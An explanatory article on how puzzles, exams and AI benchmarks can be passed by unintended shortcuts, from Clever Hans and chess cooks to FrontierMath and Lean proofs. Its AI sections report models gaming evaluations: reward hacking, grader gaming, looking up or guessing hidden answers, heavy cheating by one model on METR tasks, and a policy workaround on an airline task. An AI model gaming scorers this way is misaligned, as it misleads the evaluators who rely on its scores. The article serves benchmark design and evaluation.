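# Unintended shortcuts in puzzles and benchmarks, and how to design against them

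## How a task can be passed without the ability it was meant to test

Exams, puzzles, contests and benchmarks all depend on the inference that a solver who gets the right answers has the ability the designer wanted to test. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing solvers, which today are mostly AI models.) The inference fails when a solver can get the right answers without that ability. Designers easily miss these other methods because they tend to check only the one they expect people to use. Chess composers, examiners, psychologists and AI researchers have all run into this problem.

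### Clever Hans

In 1904 crowds came to a courtyard in Berlin to see Hans, a horse whose owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, had taught it to count. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and seemed to add, read, name musical notes and give the day of the week for a date. A commission of 13 experts under the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for trickery and found none, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*.

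Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst then settled the matter by comparing questions whose answer the questioner knew with questions whose answer nobody present knew. He reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only the horse could know the total. The horse got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated them knowing the totals.

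Pfungst used blinders to find out how the horse was getting information from the people around it. With large blinders, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests where it could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 where it could not. Smaller blinders, which von Osten had preferred, gave less clear results. The horse kept straining to look round them, and in more than a third of the tests the experimenters could not tell whether it had succeeded. In those doubtful tests it was right 72% of the time. Anyone who counted them as tests without sight would have concluded that Hans did not need to see, so partly blocking the shortcut could make it seem that there was none. Pfungst names observers who made this mistake.

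After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, which was Hans's cue to start tapping. When he reached the right count, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and held still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

Four terms describe what went wrong, and they apply to any test. The target ability is what the designer wants the task to measure, here arithmetic. The proxy is what the task scores in place of that ability, here the number of taps. The intended solution is the method the designer had in mind, which for von Osten was counting. A shortcut is a method that earns the score without the target ability, and Hans's was to watch the questioner's head. Shortcuts can take skill. Hans reacted within about a third of a second to movements that most onlookers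 never noticed, so his high marks were evidence of a remarkable ability, but not of arithmetic.

### Goodhart's law

The link between test scores and ability can break when people pick, reward or train solvers by their scores. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he held that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways such a link can fail.

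The regressional variant can arise from luck alone. Manheim and Garrabrant write the proxy as M = G + noise, where G is the goal. Cases selected for a high M will have a high G on average, but also a lot of favourable noise. If ability and luck both follow a bell curve and each accounts for half of the variation in an exam's marks, then the best estimate of a candidate's ability when they score 20 points above average is only 10 points above average. More accurate exams reduce this error, but any inexact measure will have some of it.

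A separate problem, the extremal variant, is that extreme scores can lie outside the range in which anyone has checked the link between score and ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* points out that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are that long. An estimate that high therefore depends on a handful of tasks.

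In the causal variant, the person using the measure acts on it in a way that changes what it means. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of students who sit two tests with correlated scores. If their teacher trains them in general test-taking skills, this changes one of the causes of doing well on both tests, and the scores will probably be less correlated than before. A cruder case is a teacher who alters the marks, which changes them without affecting what the students have learned.

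In the adversarial variant, a second party has its own aims. For example, developers want to rank high on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents (models that act in several steps with tools). The Terminal-Bench team's *Leaderboard integrity update* lists a developer that had changed the time limits in its submission. The developer replied that it had not known this was cheating, and soon resubmitted. The team's definition of cheating also covers giving an agent information about specific tasks.

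Luck and overstretched scales distort scores even when every solver works as the designer hoped. Shortcuts belong mainly to the causal and adversarial variants, where somebody acts on the score. Hans fits the adversarial variant because he was after carrots rather than the arithmetic von Osten wanted, although neither was an adversary in the ordinary sense.

### From an unused shortcut to a learned one

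A task can contain a shortcut for years without it affecting scores. The shortcut starts to matter when something pushes solvers towards it, and Pfungst's account of how the horse Hans probably learned its trick, over years of sincere teaching, shows that this can happen unintentionally. During lessons its owner, von Osten, would bend down to watch the hoof and straighten up at the right count. At first Hans sometimes stopped at that moment and sometimes carried on, and it got a carrot only when it stopped. The pins, balls and spoken numbers changed from one exercise to the next, while von Osten's movement stayed the same, so Hans learned to respond to the movement. As the horse improved, von Osten grew less tense and moved less, and Hans learned to follow fainter and fainter signals, which made the shortcut harder to see.

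Developers of AI models face the same difficulty with reinforcement learning, a method of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. They have to design the training tasks carefully, NIST's *Background* explains, or the model may settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

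Selecting for the best score can also favour shortcuts, even without any training. If one entrant in a hundred happens on a shortcut, that entrant will come out on top. This is why a designer learns so little from a trial run with a few well-behaved colleagues, who lack the strong incentive to look for shortcuts that a prize gives contestants.

It is less clear whether stronger solvers take more shortcuts. NIST cites an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that no model could solve honestly, and the more capable models generally cheated more. In the cybersecurity tests described in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time, but the rate showed no clear trend with capability. The institute attributes much of the variation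 to how developers train their models. Both findings may be right, because cheating was the only way to pass the impossible benchmarks, whereas most of the institute's tasks had an honest solution that a strong model could find.

### Five places where a shortcut can lie

A designer who wants to look for shortcuts needs to know where to look. There are five places.

- The puzzle's own logic may allow a second solution. Chess composers call a solution that the composer did not intend a cook.
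- The wording of a question may contain a cue, an incidental feature that gives the answer away. A correct option that is always the longest one is a cue.
- A cheaper method may reach the answer. A computer can try every possibility, and a solver who has rehearsed thousands of similar tasks may have nothing left to work out.
- The scorer, meaning the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded, may accept something that is not a solution.
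- The answer itself may leak, so that the solver can reach it during the test, in a file, on the web or from somebody in the room.

Hans's questioner knew the answer and unintentionally leaked it to him. Pfungst used two kinds of control, and the difference between them is still useful to designers. Blinders block only visual cues, and only if they fit. Making sure that nobody present knows the answer prevents leaks through any channel.

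The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre and part of NIST, calls the exploitation of a faulty scorer "grader gaming". CAISI explains that the evaluator wants the solver to fix a problem in some software, but the automatic scorer checks only that the software passes certain tests. An attempt can therefore satisfy the scorer without fixing the problem.

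CAISI calls a leaked answer "solution contamination". The solver uses information that the evaluator did not intend it to have and that it would lack in the real situation the test imitates. For instance, a programmer fixing a new bug cannot look up how somebody fixed it later. CAISI distinguishes this from the better-known contamination of training data, in which the benchmark was part of the data the model learned from. An answer can leak during a test even if the benchmark is newer than the model.

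CAISI searched the records of its past evaluations for both types of cheating. Hamin and Edelman (2025) report that models cheated successfully in 0.1% to 4.8% of task attempts, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. These figures are lower bounds, since the search may have missed cases. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common, which suggests that the figures are low partly because of luck and sound design, and not only because models often didn't try to cheat.

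### Whose intention counts

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has built it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". Unlike the usual meaning of "cheating", this definition does not require that the solver understood, or should have understood, that its route was unwelcome. The solver need not break a stated rule either, because the evaluator's intention is what matters for measurement.

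NIST gives two reasons for this. A model that scores well through a loophole may not do as well on work outside the test, where the loophole is missing. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair by penalising models that keep to the spirit of the instructions. Neither reason depends on the solver's state of mind. Hans didn't know it was doing anything wrong, but its score was still no evidence that it could do arithmetic.

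Evaluators would also often get stuck if they had to prove bad faith. When AISI asked models about their own attempts at cheating, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and AISI acknowledges that some may have misunderstood the rules. AISI defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules, taken to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit. This definition relies more on the rules than CAISI's does and is easier to apply to a single attempt, provided someone has defined the task's scope. CAISI's definition also covers routes that nobody thought to forbid.

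The evaluator's intention is an imperfect standard, though, because the solver's idea is sometimes better. In one task from τ2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, a model acts for an airline that does not let basic economy passengers change their flights. The expected response is a refusal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 instead proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flights, since the airline's policy let any passenger change cabin and let passengers in higher cabins change flights. The scorer marked this as a failure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but concedes that in other contexts getting around a constraint this way could count as reward hacking.

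In the model's system card, the technical report that accompanied it, Anthropic describes the upgrade less favorably, as a way to follow the letter of the policy while reaching an outcome the policy existed to prevent. The model also got around the policy by cancelling the booking and making a new one. When the testers reworded the policy to rule out every way of changing a flight, the model stopped using both workarounds. Anthropic advises against using the airline tasks to compare models.

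The right verdict depends on the target ability. If the task is meant to measure how well an agent helps customers within the written rules, the model showed that ability and the scorer produced a false fail, the rejection of a correct attempt. If it is meant to measure whether an agent respects the airline's aims, the model should have refused and the low mark was correct. A departure from the intended solution does not settle the verdict by itself, because a route the designer didn't foresee may still use the target ability. CAISI's test works when the evaluator has a definite intention, but here the policy's wording left that intention open.

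### How shortcuts can reverse a ranking

Many people who use a benchmark care less about the scores than about who comes first. Suppose that 30% of its items have a shortcut. Solver A can truly solve 60% of the items and takes no shortcuts, so it scores 60%. Solver B can truly solve 45% and takes every shortcut. It passes the 30% of items that have one, plus 45% of the remaining 70%:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.615

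B scores 61.5% and finishes ahead of a solver that is better by 15 points.

The sum assumes that B could solve 45% of the items with shortcuts without using the shortcuts, just as it solves 45% of the others. That may well be false. B would score 45% if all the shortcuts were in items it could solve anyway, and 75% if they were all in items it could not. A designer who knows only how many items are faulty therefore knows little about how much the shortcuts inflate the score.

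If shortcuts are independent of which items B can solve, B overtakes A once more than about 27% of the items have a shortcut that B takes. If 30% of the items have one, B has to take more than nine in ten of them to overtake A. If both solvers took every shortcut, A would score 72% and lead by 10.5 points, compared with a true gap of 15. Shortcuts therefore narrow the gap between solvers when everyone takes them, and can change the order when only some do.

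Both outcomes occur in real benchmarks. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, or 31%, close to the share in the example. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents but hardly changed the ranking. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.958, where 1 would mean no change. On balance, the defects had made agents fail tasks they would otherwise have passed, and they seem to have affected most agents to a similar degree.

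METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness, the software that shows a model its tasks and carries out its actions. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, ranks above GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counts as failure and may rank far below it if cheating counts as success. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Even the 11.3-hour estimate has an interval of 5 to 40 hours, which is too wide to establish which of the two models ranks higher.

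## Checking a puzzle for second solutions and guessable answers

Some shortcuts lie in the puzzle itself, so a designer can look for them before anyone attempts it. The puzzle may have a second solution, or an answer that a solver can reach by luck or a good hunch. Chess composers have long had strict rules about second solutions, so their practice is a useful place to start.

### Cooks in chess problems

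In the most common type of chess problem, the composer invents a position and asks the solver to force checkmate within a set number of moves, however Black defends. Only one first move, called the key, should work. If another first move also forces mate in time, that move is called a cook, and judges treat the problem as unsound. The composer has usually built the position around an idea, such as two black pieces that get in each other's way. A solver who finds the cook can answer correctly without noticing that idea.

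Composers allow some alternatives. Helpmates, in which Black helps White give mate, often have several solutions that the composer planned around a common theme. Composers also often forgive a dual, which is a choice of White moves after the key, if it comes in a side line and the problem is otherwise strong. Designers of other tasks can likewise allow a free choice in a step that isn't there to test anything, since it does little harm.

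A computer can check a mate in two completely by trying every first move by White, every reply by Black and every second move by White. If White has about 40 moves at each turn and Black has 20, there are 40 × 20 × 40 = 32,000 lines of play. A first move solves the problem if White can give mate after every Black reply. If the computer finds exactly one such move, and it is the composer's key, the problem has no cook (unintended solution). If it finds none, the composer has overlooked a defence.

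Each extra move multiplies the work by about 800, so a mate in four has some 20 billion lines. The program can skip most of them by dropping a first move as soon as it finds one black reply that escapes mate.

Composers also rely on each other to find cooks. After the judge of a composing tournament publishes the awards, anyone can report a cook, usually for about three months, and the judge may then change the result. To repair a cooked problem, the composer typically adds or moves a piece. Composers dislike idle pieces, but they accept one that only rules out an unintended solution.

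### Plaskett's Puzzle

An endgame study asks White to win or draw without any limit on the number of moves, which makes it much harder to check. The Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen created one of the most famous studies, Plaskett's Puzzle, around 1970. The English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to other players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. According to accounts from the time, several strong grandmasters analysed it and only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it.

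The study has a flaw. On the fourth move White promotes a pawn to a queen, and van Breukelen expected Black to reply with a knight check that also attacks the new queen. The rest of the solution, a long zigzag by White's bishop, follows from that check. Analysts later noticed that Black could move the king to g4 instead, after which White has no immediate way to win. Some think Black can then draw, while others think White still wins with a quiet queen move, though the win is hard to see.

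Here the intended solution itself may fail. This is not strictly a cook, because White has not gained a second way to win. A designer needs to check for both faults, and checking only the expected line will reveal neither. The knight check was the obvious reply, so people looking for the beautiful solution had little reason to consider a king move. The position is easily repaired by putting the black knight on a different square or adding a white pawn on h2, but the flawed version is still better known.

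### Searching a Sudoku for a second solution

In a Sudoku, the solver fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, every column and every three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. The setter supplies some digits as clues and promises that only one full grid fits them. A computer can check that promise with a simple search:

1. Pick an empty cell, preferably the one with the fewest possible digits.
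2. Enter one of those digits and move on to another empty cell.
3. If a cell has no possible digit left, return to the latest choice and try the next digit there.
4. If the grid is full, record the solution, then carry on as if that attempt had failed.
5. Stop on finding a second solution, or when no choices are left to try.

Careless setters leave out step 4. A program that stops at the first full grid has shown only that the puzzle can be solved. To show that the solution is unique, the program has to rule out every alternative.

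Setters often begin with a full grid and remove digits one at a time. They run the search after each removal and put the digit back if a second solution appears. They can reject some puzzles without searching. If the clues contain no 4 and no 7, for instance, swapping all the 4s and 7s in any solution gives another solution. A Sudoku with only one solution therefore needs at least eight different digits among its clues.

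The same approach works for other puzzles whose rules a computer can check. A setter who knows the intended solution can give a solving program all the rules and add one requiring the answer to differ somewhere from that solution. Any answer the program finds is a cook. If it proves that no such answer exists, the intended solution is unique. The check is reliable only if the rules the setter enters match the published ones. If the program applies a restriction that the published instructions leave out, it can miss solutions that those instructions allow.

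### Using the promise of a single solution

Even when a puzzle has only one answer, there may be many ways to reach it. Experienced Sudoku solvers, for example, use the setter's promise that the solution is unique as an extra clue. The best-known technique of this kind is the "unique rectangle".

Suppose four empty cells in a Sudoku form the corners of a rectangle that lies in two rows, two columns and two boxes. The solver has worked out that three corners can hold only 4 or 7, and that the last can hold 4, 7 or 9. If the last corner held 4 or 7, 4s and 7s would alternate around the rectangle. Swapping them would leave the same digits in every row, column and box, so the puzzle would have two solutions. The setter has promised only one, so the last corner must be 9.

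This argument is valid and can save a lot of work. Since the clues fit only one grid, they must also lead to the 9 without the promise of a single solution, but that route may be much longer, and the setter may have designed the puzzle around it. Looking for cooks doesn't prevent this shortcut and in fact makes it safer, because the argument can give a wrong digit only when the puzzle has more than one solution.

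A setter can test for this by rating the puzzle twice with a program that imitates human techniques, once with uniqueness arguments allowed and once without. If a supposedly hard puzzle becomes easy when they are allowed, its difficulty depends on solvers not knowing them. The setter could also stop promising a single solution, and instead ask how many solutions each grid has and include some grids with two, so that solvers can't assume there is only one.

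### The hole through the sphere

A well-known geometry puzzle has the same weakness. Someone drills a straight, round hole through the centre of a solid sphere. The hole is 6 inches long, measured along its wall from rim to rim. What volume of the sphere is left?

The question gives neither the radius of the sphere, R, nor the radius of the hole, a. Let h be the length of the hole. A line from the centre of the sphere to the rim of the hole has length R, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

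R² = a² + (h/2)²

Now slice the remaining solid at right angles to the hole, at a distance z from the centre. The slice is a disc with a smaller disc missing from its middle, and its area is

π(R² − z²) − πa² = π(h²/4 − z²)

Both R and a have dropped out. Adding up the slices from z = −h/2 to z = h/2 gives

V = π(h³/4 − h³/12) = πh³/6

For h = 6, the volume is 36π cubic inches, or about 113. A wide hole through a huge sphere leaves a thin ring with the same volume as the thick ring left by a narrow hole through a small sphere.

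A solver can get the answer much faster by assuming that the puzzle has only one. The question doesn't give the width of the hole, so under that assumption the width can't matter, and the solver can set it to zero. A hole 6 inches long with zero width removes nothing from a sphere 6 inches across, so the remaining volume is that of the whole sphere, (4/3)π × 3³, which is also 36π.

Whether this is a flaw depends on which ability the puzzle is meant to test. It is a flaw in a calculus exam, because a student can get full marks without setting up an integral. In a contest meant to reward ingenuity, spotting the shortcut is arguably better than integrating. But even then, the solver has shown only that the answer is 36π if the question has one answer, and has assumed the surprising fact that the width makes no difference. A mathematician who met the problem in research would have to prove that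 fact, because nobody would have guaranteed it.

The examiner can block the shortcut by giving more information, such as that the sphere is 10 inches across and the hole is 8 inches wide. The hole is then 6 inches long and the answer is still 36π, but solvers can no longer infer from the question that the width is irrelevant. A solver who sets the width to zero gets the volume of the whole 10-inch sphere, which is more than four times too big. The examiner could also ask for a proof that the volume depends only on h, and so mark the step that the shortcut skips.

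Another method is to include some questions that have no single answer and to accept "not enough information" as a reply. The surface area of the drilled sphere makes a good companion question, because a solver who relies on the zero-width trick will get the volume right but the surface area wrong. The area, including the wall of the hole, is 2πh(R + a), which depends on the hole's width. The trick gives 36π square inches, but the 10-inch sphere with the 8-inch hole has a surface area of 108π square inches.

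### How often a guess succeeds

A solver may also guess instead of reasoning. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. If a solver knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest blindly, its expected score is k + 0.25(1 − k), so a score of 40% corresponds to knowing only 20% of the answers. Real solvers usually do better than blind guessing because they can rule out some options or pick up cues in the wording.

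Asking solvers to write their own answer removes the 25% floor, but the chance of a lucky guess also depends on how many tries they get. If each guess independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n guesses succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per guess | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 94.4% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
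| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

If each guess has a 1% chance of being right, a solver with 50 independent tries will guess the answer about two times in five. A solver that never repeats a guess does better. If there are 100 equally likely answers, 50 different guesses will include the right one half the time. To keep the risk below 1% over 50 independent tries, each guess needs to have less than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being right.

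The designer decides what counts as a try. A solver that can submit only one answer and gets no feedback gains nothing from making 50 guesses in private. All 50 count as tries if the scorer replies "wrong, try again", or if the evaluator runs the solver 50 times and counts the task as solved when any run succeeds.

### FrontierMath's "guessproof" rule

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains hundreds of unpublished problems that typically take specialists hours or days. A program marks the answers, which are whole numbers or other objects that it can compare exactly. The answers were meant to be "guessproof", with less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematics. Problem writers aimed for this by choosing questions with large numbers or complicated objects as answers, and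 reviewers checked each problem for guessability.

The 1% limit on guessing left less margin at the time than it may seem, because none of the six leading models that Epoch AI tested in November 2024 solved more than 2% of the problems. If every problem had been close to the limit, blind guessing could have produced half of a 2% score. The problems also varied in how well they resisted guessing. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who contributed some of them, later wrote that he had not fully taken in the requirement. Another contributor treated it as a critical constraint.

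The reviewers also looked for ordinary mistakes. In a second review of a random sample, about 1 problem in 20 had errors that needed correcting, a rate Besiroglu and colleagues considered comparable to that of other major benchmarks. They did not report separately how many problems turned out to be guessable.

That estimate proved much too low. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and most of the flags seemed valid. After human checks, Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest set, 19 of the 50 problems needed correction or removal.

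Expert reviewers working by hand had evidently missed most of the errors. Such problems are hard to review because finding a wrong answer means redoing the hours of specialist work needed to solve them. Even a public sample problem contained a nonsensical formula for about four months before anyone seems to have reported it, although the problem's author believed solvers could tell what was intended.

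The benchmark has since lost most of its ability to distinguish the best models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so comparisons between its models and others call for some caution. Blind guessing can't explain the score, however, because it would add less than one expected correct answer over the 43 problems.

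### Right answers from unproved patterns

Large answers protect against luck, but a solver can also make an educated guess. Consider this question: what is the sum of the cubes of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000? The answer has 24 digits, so nobody will hit on it by chance. But the sums for the first four cases are 1, 9, 36 and 100. These are the squares of 1, 3, 6 and 10, which are themselves the running totals 1, 1 + 2, 1 + 2 + 3 and so on. A solver who assumes that this continues can square the sum of the first million numbers and get

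(1,000,000 × 1,000,001 / 2)² = 250,000,500,000,250,000,000,000

The solver reached the correct answer without proving anything. If the puzzle was meant to test whether the solver could prove the pattern, the size of the number did not prevent this shortcut.

Epoch AI found models doing this on FrontierMath itself. It asked 14 mathematicians to study 29 attempts by o3-mini-high, a model from early 2025, using records from OpenAI. Thirteen of the attempts had reached the right answer. In one of these, the model formed a correct conjecture by informal reasoning and used it to solve the problem without trying to prove it. Epoch AI calls this "cheesing" and found it in a substantial minority of the correct attempts.

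Not everyone would call this a fault in the solver. Mathematicians often form conjectures from small cases, and finding the right one can be the hardest part of a problem. But a benchmark that compares only final answers doesn't measure whether the solver could have proved its answer, so high scores are better evidence of the ability to find answers than of the ability to prove them.

A designer can choose a question in which the early pattern is misleading. One example is the number of regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of points on its edge and no three lines cross at the same point inside. With 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, there are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. With 6 points there are 31, not the 32 that doubling predicts. With 100 points there are only 3,926,176, while doubling predicts a 30-digit number. The question catches solvers who assume that the numbers double,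 but not those who fit a fourth-degree polynomial to the first five values, because the true formula is a polynomial of that degree. A misleading pattern blocks the guess the designer expected, but a solver with a computer can work out more cases and try many formulas.

Small numerical answers are even weaker evidence of a valid solution. A problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad has a snail crossing a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns with hidden monsters on it, and asks for the fewest attempts that guarantee success, which is 3. Epoch AI gave the problem ten times to xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, and never received a valid solution. But *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* reports that several of the attempts ended with the number 3. The model's strategy was to use two attempts to find the monsters in two neighbouring columns and then zigzag between them, which fails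 if those monsters are diagonally next to each other. A scorer that checked only the final number would have passed the attempts that answered 3, whereas human examiners at the Olympiad read the whole argument.

### Guessing secret strings

In some tasks the answer is arbitrary, so a solver has no pattern to extrapolate. Cybench is a benchmark of hacking challenges in which the solver has to break into a system or examine files to find a secret string, called a flag. In late 2025, CAISI searched its records for models that had tried to guess the flag without solving the challenge, usually by combining words and hints from the task description. All 14 models had tried this on at least one of the 40 tasks, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none ever succeeded.

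A mathematical answer can be derived from the question, so a partial understanding of the question can be enough to find it. A well-chosen flag has no such connection to its challenge. If it consists of 16 random characters from an alphabet of 16, there are about 18 billion billion possibilities, and even a million guesses are very unlikely to find it. A random flag takes no more effort to create than one built from words that suit the challenge's theme, and it is harder to guess.

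Judging by the failed guesses, a stuck solver will often guess, so a guessable answer will probably get guessed. An unguessable flag doesn't prevent other shortcuts, however. On a few Cybench tasks, models got the flag by looking it up online.

### Asking for a proof that a computer can check

In mathematics, the most thorough defence against guessing is to require a proof as the answer. Until recently this meant paying experts to read every attempt. Mathematicians can now write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step down to the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how quickly the work of producing formal proofs has shrunk. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line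 formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Epoch AI's newer benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. For each one, a model must submit a Lean proof that the conjecture is true or that it is false. A model that guessed would be right half the time, but a correct guess scores nothing without the proof.

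The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so a short-answer version would be easy to guess. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) instead turns the problem into three conjectures, one for each number, and requires a proof or disproof of each.

The scorer compares the submission with a trusted copy of the conjecture. It rejects proofs that prove only a similar-looking statement, redefine a term in the conjecture, or assume what they should establish. It also rechecks every step on a different computer from the one the model used. The evaluators still have to trust the small core program that checks the logic, the software that makes the comparison, and the isolated environment where that software runs.

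Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models with a limit of $300 per attempt. Only GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, settled any of the conjectures, and it settled two. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, a count that includes solutions from outside the benchmark. Many of the solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI.

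Requiring a formal proof can fail a model that has found a correct argument. Some mathematics is hard to express in Lean, and Lean's library may lack a standard result that the argument needs. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason. The designer accepts a larger number of false fails in order to avoid false passes, which is probably a good trade when the claim is that a model can do new mathematics.

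### When the formal statement is wrong

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the designer intended. Suppose a conjecture is about all sequences with certain properties, and the person who writes it in Lean adds a condition that no sequence can meet. The statement is then true because it applies to nothing, and a solver can prove it in a few lines. The proof is correct, but it doesn't settle the original conjecture.

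Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. In an earlier project, an AI agent worked through 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. One of them asked about the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with several technical meanings, and a proof checker can't determine which one Erdős meant. The agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, while a third reading remains unsolved.

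FrontierMath Erdős therefore still depends on human judgement for its formal statements. Fifty of them came from an open library that Google DeepMind maintains, and an AI system wrote the other 18. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who chose the problems, reviewed each of the 18 to make sure it matched the original problem. Where the library had several versions of a problem, he picked the one that represented it best. The main practical advantage of the method is that reviewing 68 statements is far less work than reviewing 68 research-level proofs.

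A further mismatch can arise if the target ability is writing a correct proof in ordinary language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may quietly replace a faulty argument with one that works. Lean then accepts the result, and readers may wrongly conclude that the written proof was sound. The paper reports that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written version.

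Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, so automated translation will never be completely safe. A benchmark that tests only whether a model can prove a given formal statement still works, because any valid proof counts and only the statement needs a faithful translation. But a designer who wants to score the written argument needs someone to read it.

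Testing a formal statement on cases with known answers often reveals mistakes in it. If the designer can derive something false from the statement, or if it settles a famous special case in one line, the translation is wrong. If a model gives a very short proof of a conjecture that experts have failed to settle for decades, the designer should reread the formal statement before announcing a solution. The statement may be wrong, though the conjecture may also have been easier than anyone thought.

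## Testing whether questions can be answered with part of them removed

A puzzle's wording can reveal its answer, even when there is only one answer and it is too unusual to guess blindly. A designer can look for such cues by hiding a part of each question that solvers ought to need and checking whether they can still answer. If people can pass a reading test without seeing the passage, for example, the test isn't measuring how well they read.

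AI researchers call a solver that sees only part of each question a partial-input baseline. Running one takes four steps:

1. Choose a part that the target ability requires, such as the question above a list of options, or the image in a question about an image.
2. Remove that part from every item and keep the rest.
3. Run a solver on what remains.
4. Compare its score with the score from guessing.

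The solver in step 3 can be an existing model that the designer asks for answers. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes a version in which researchers instead train a new model on shortened items and test it on others. Training takes more work, but the model can learn the habits of the people who wrote the test.

The guessing score in step 4 can be higher than one divided by the number of options. If 60% of the answers in a yes-or-no test are "yes", a solver that always says "yes" scores 60%, so that is the guessing score.

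### How many questions contain a cue

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with two options each, and a solver that sees only the options gets 62% right. If the solver were guessing, the standard error of its score would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.58 percentage points. Its score is 12 points above chance, or about 7.6 standard errors, so luck can't explain it. With 100 questions, the same score would be only 2.4 standard errors above chance.

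The score also gives a rough idea of how many questions are faulty. Let c be the share that contain a cue, and assume the solver always gets those right and guesses the rest:

c + 0.5(1 − c) = 0.62

This gives c = 0.24, so 24% of the questions contain a cue. For any partial-input score s and guessing score g, the formula is c = (s − g)/(1 − g).

Real cues are less reliable than that. If each cue points to the right option only 80% of the time, then 0.8c + 0.5(1 − c) = 0.62 and c rises to 40%. Weaker cues have to appear in more questions to produce the same score, so 24% is a minimum.

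### Test-wiseness in human exams

Examiners worried about cues long before AI researchers did. *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness* traces the idea of test-wiseness to Thorndike in 1951 and quotes Millman, Bishop and Ebel's 1965 definition of it as the "capacity to utilize the characteristics and formats of the test" to get a high score.

The best-known cue is that the longest option is often correct. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* explains that even experienced writers make the correct option longest because they want it to be indisputable. Test-wise students also know that options containing "always" or "never" are usually false, and that one of two contradictory options is probably correct.

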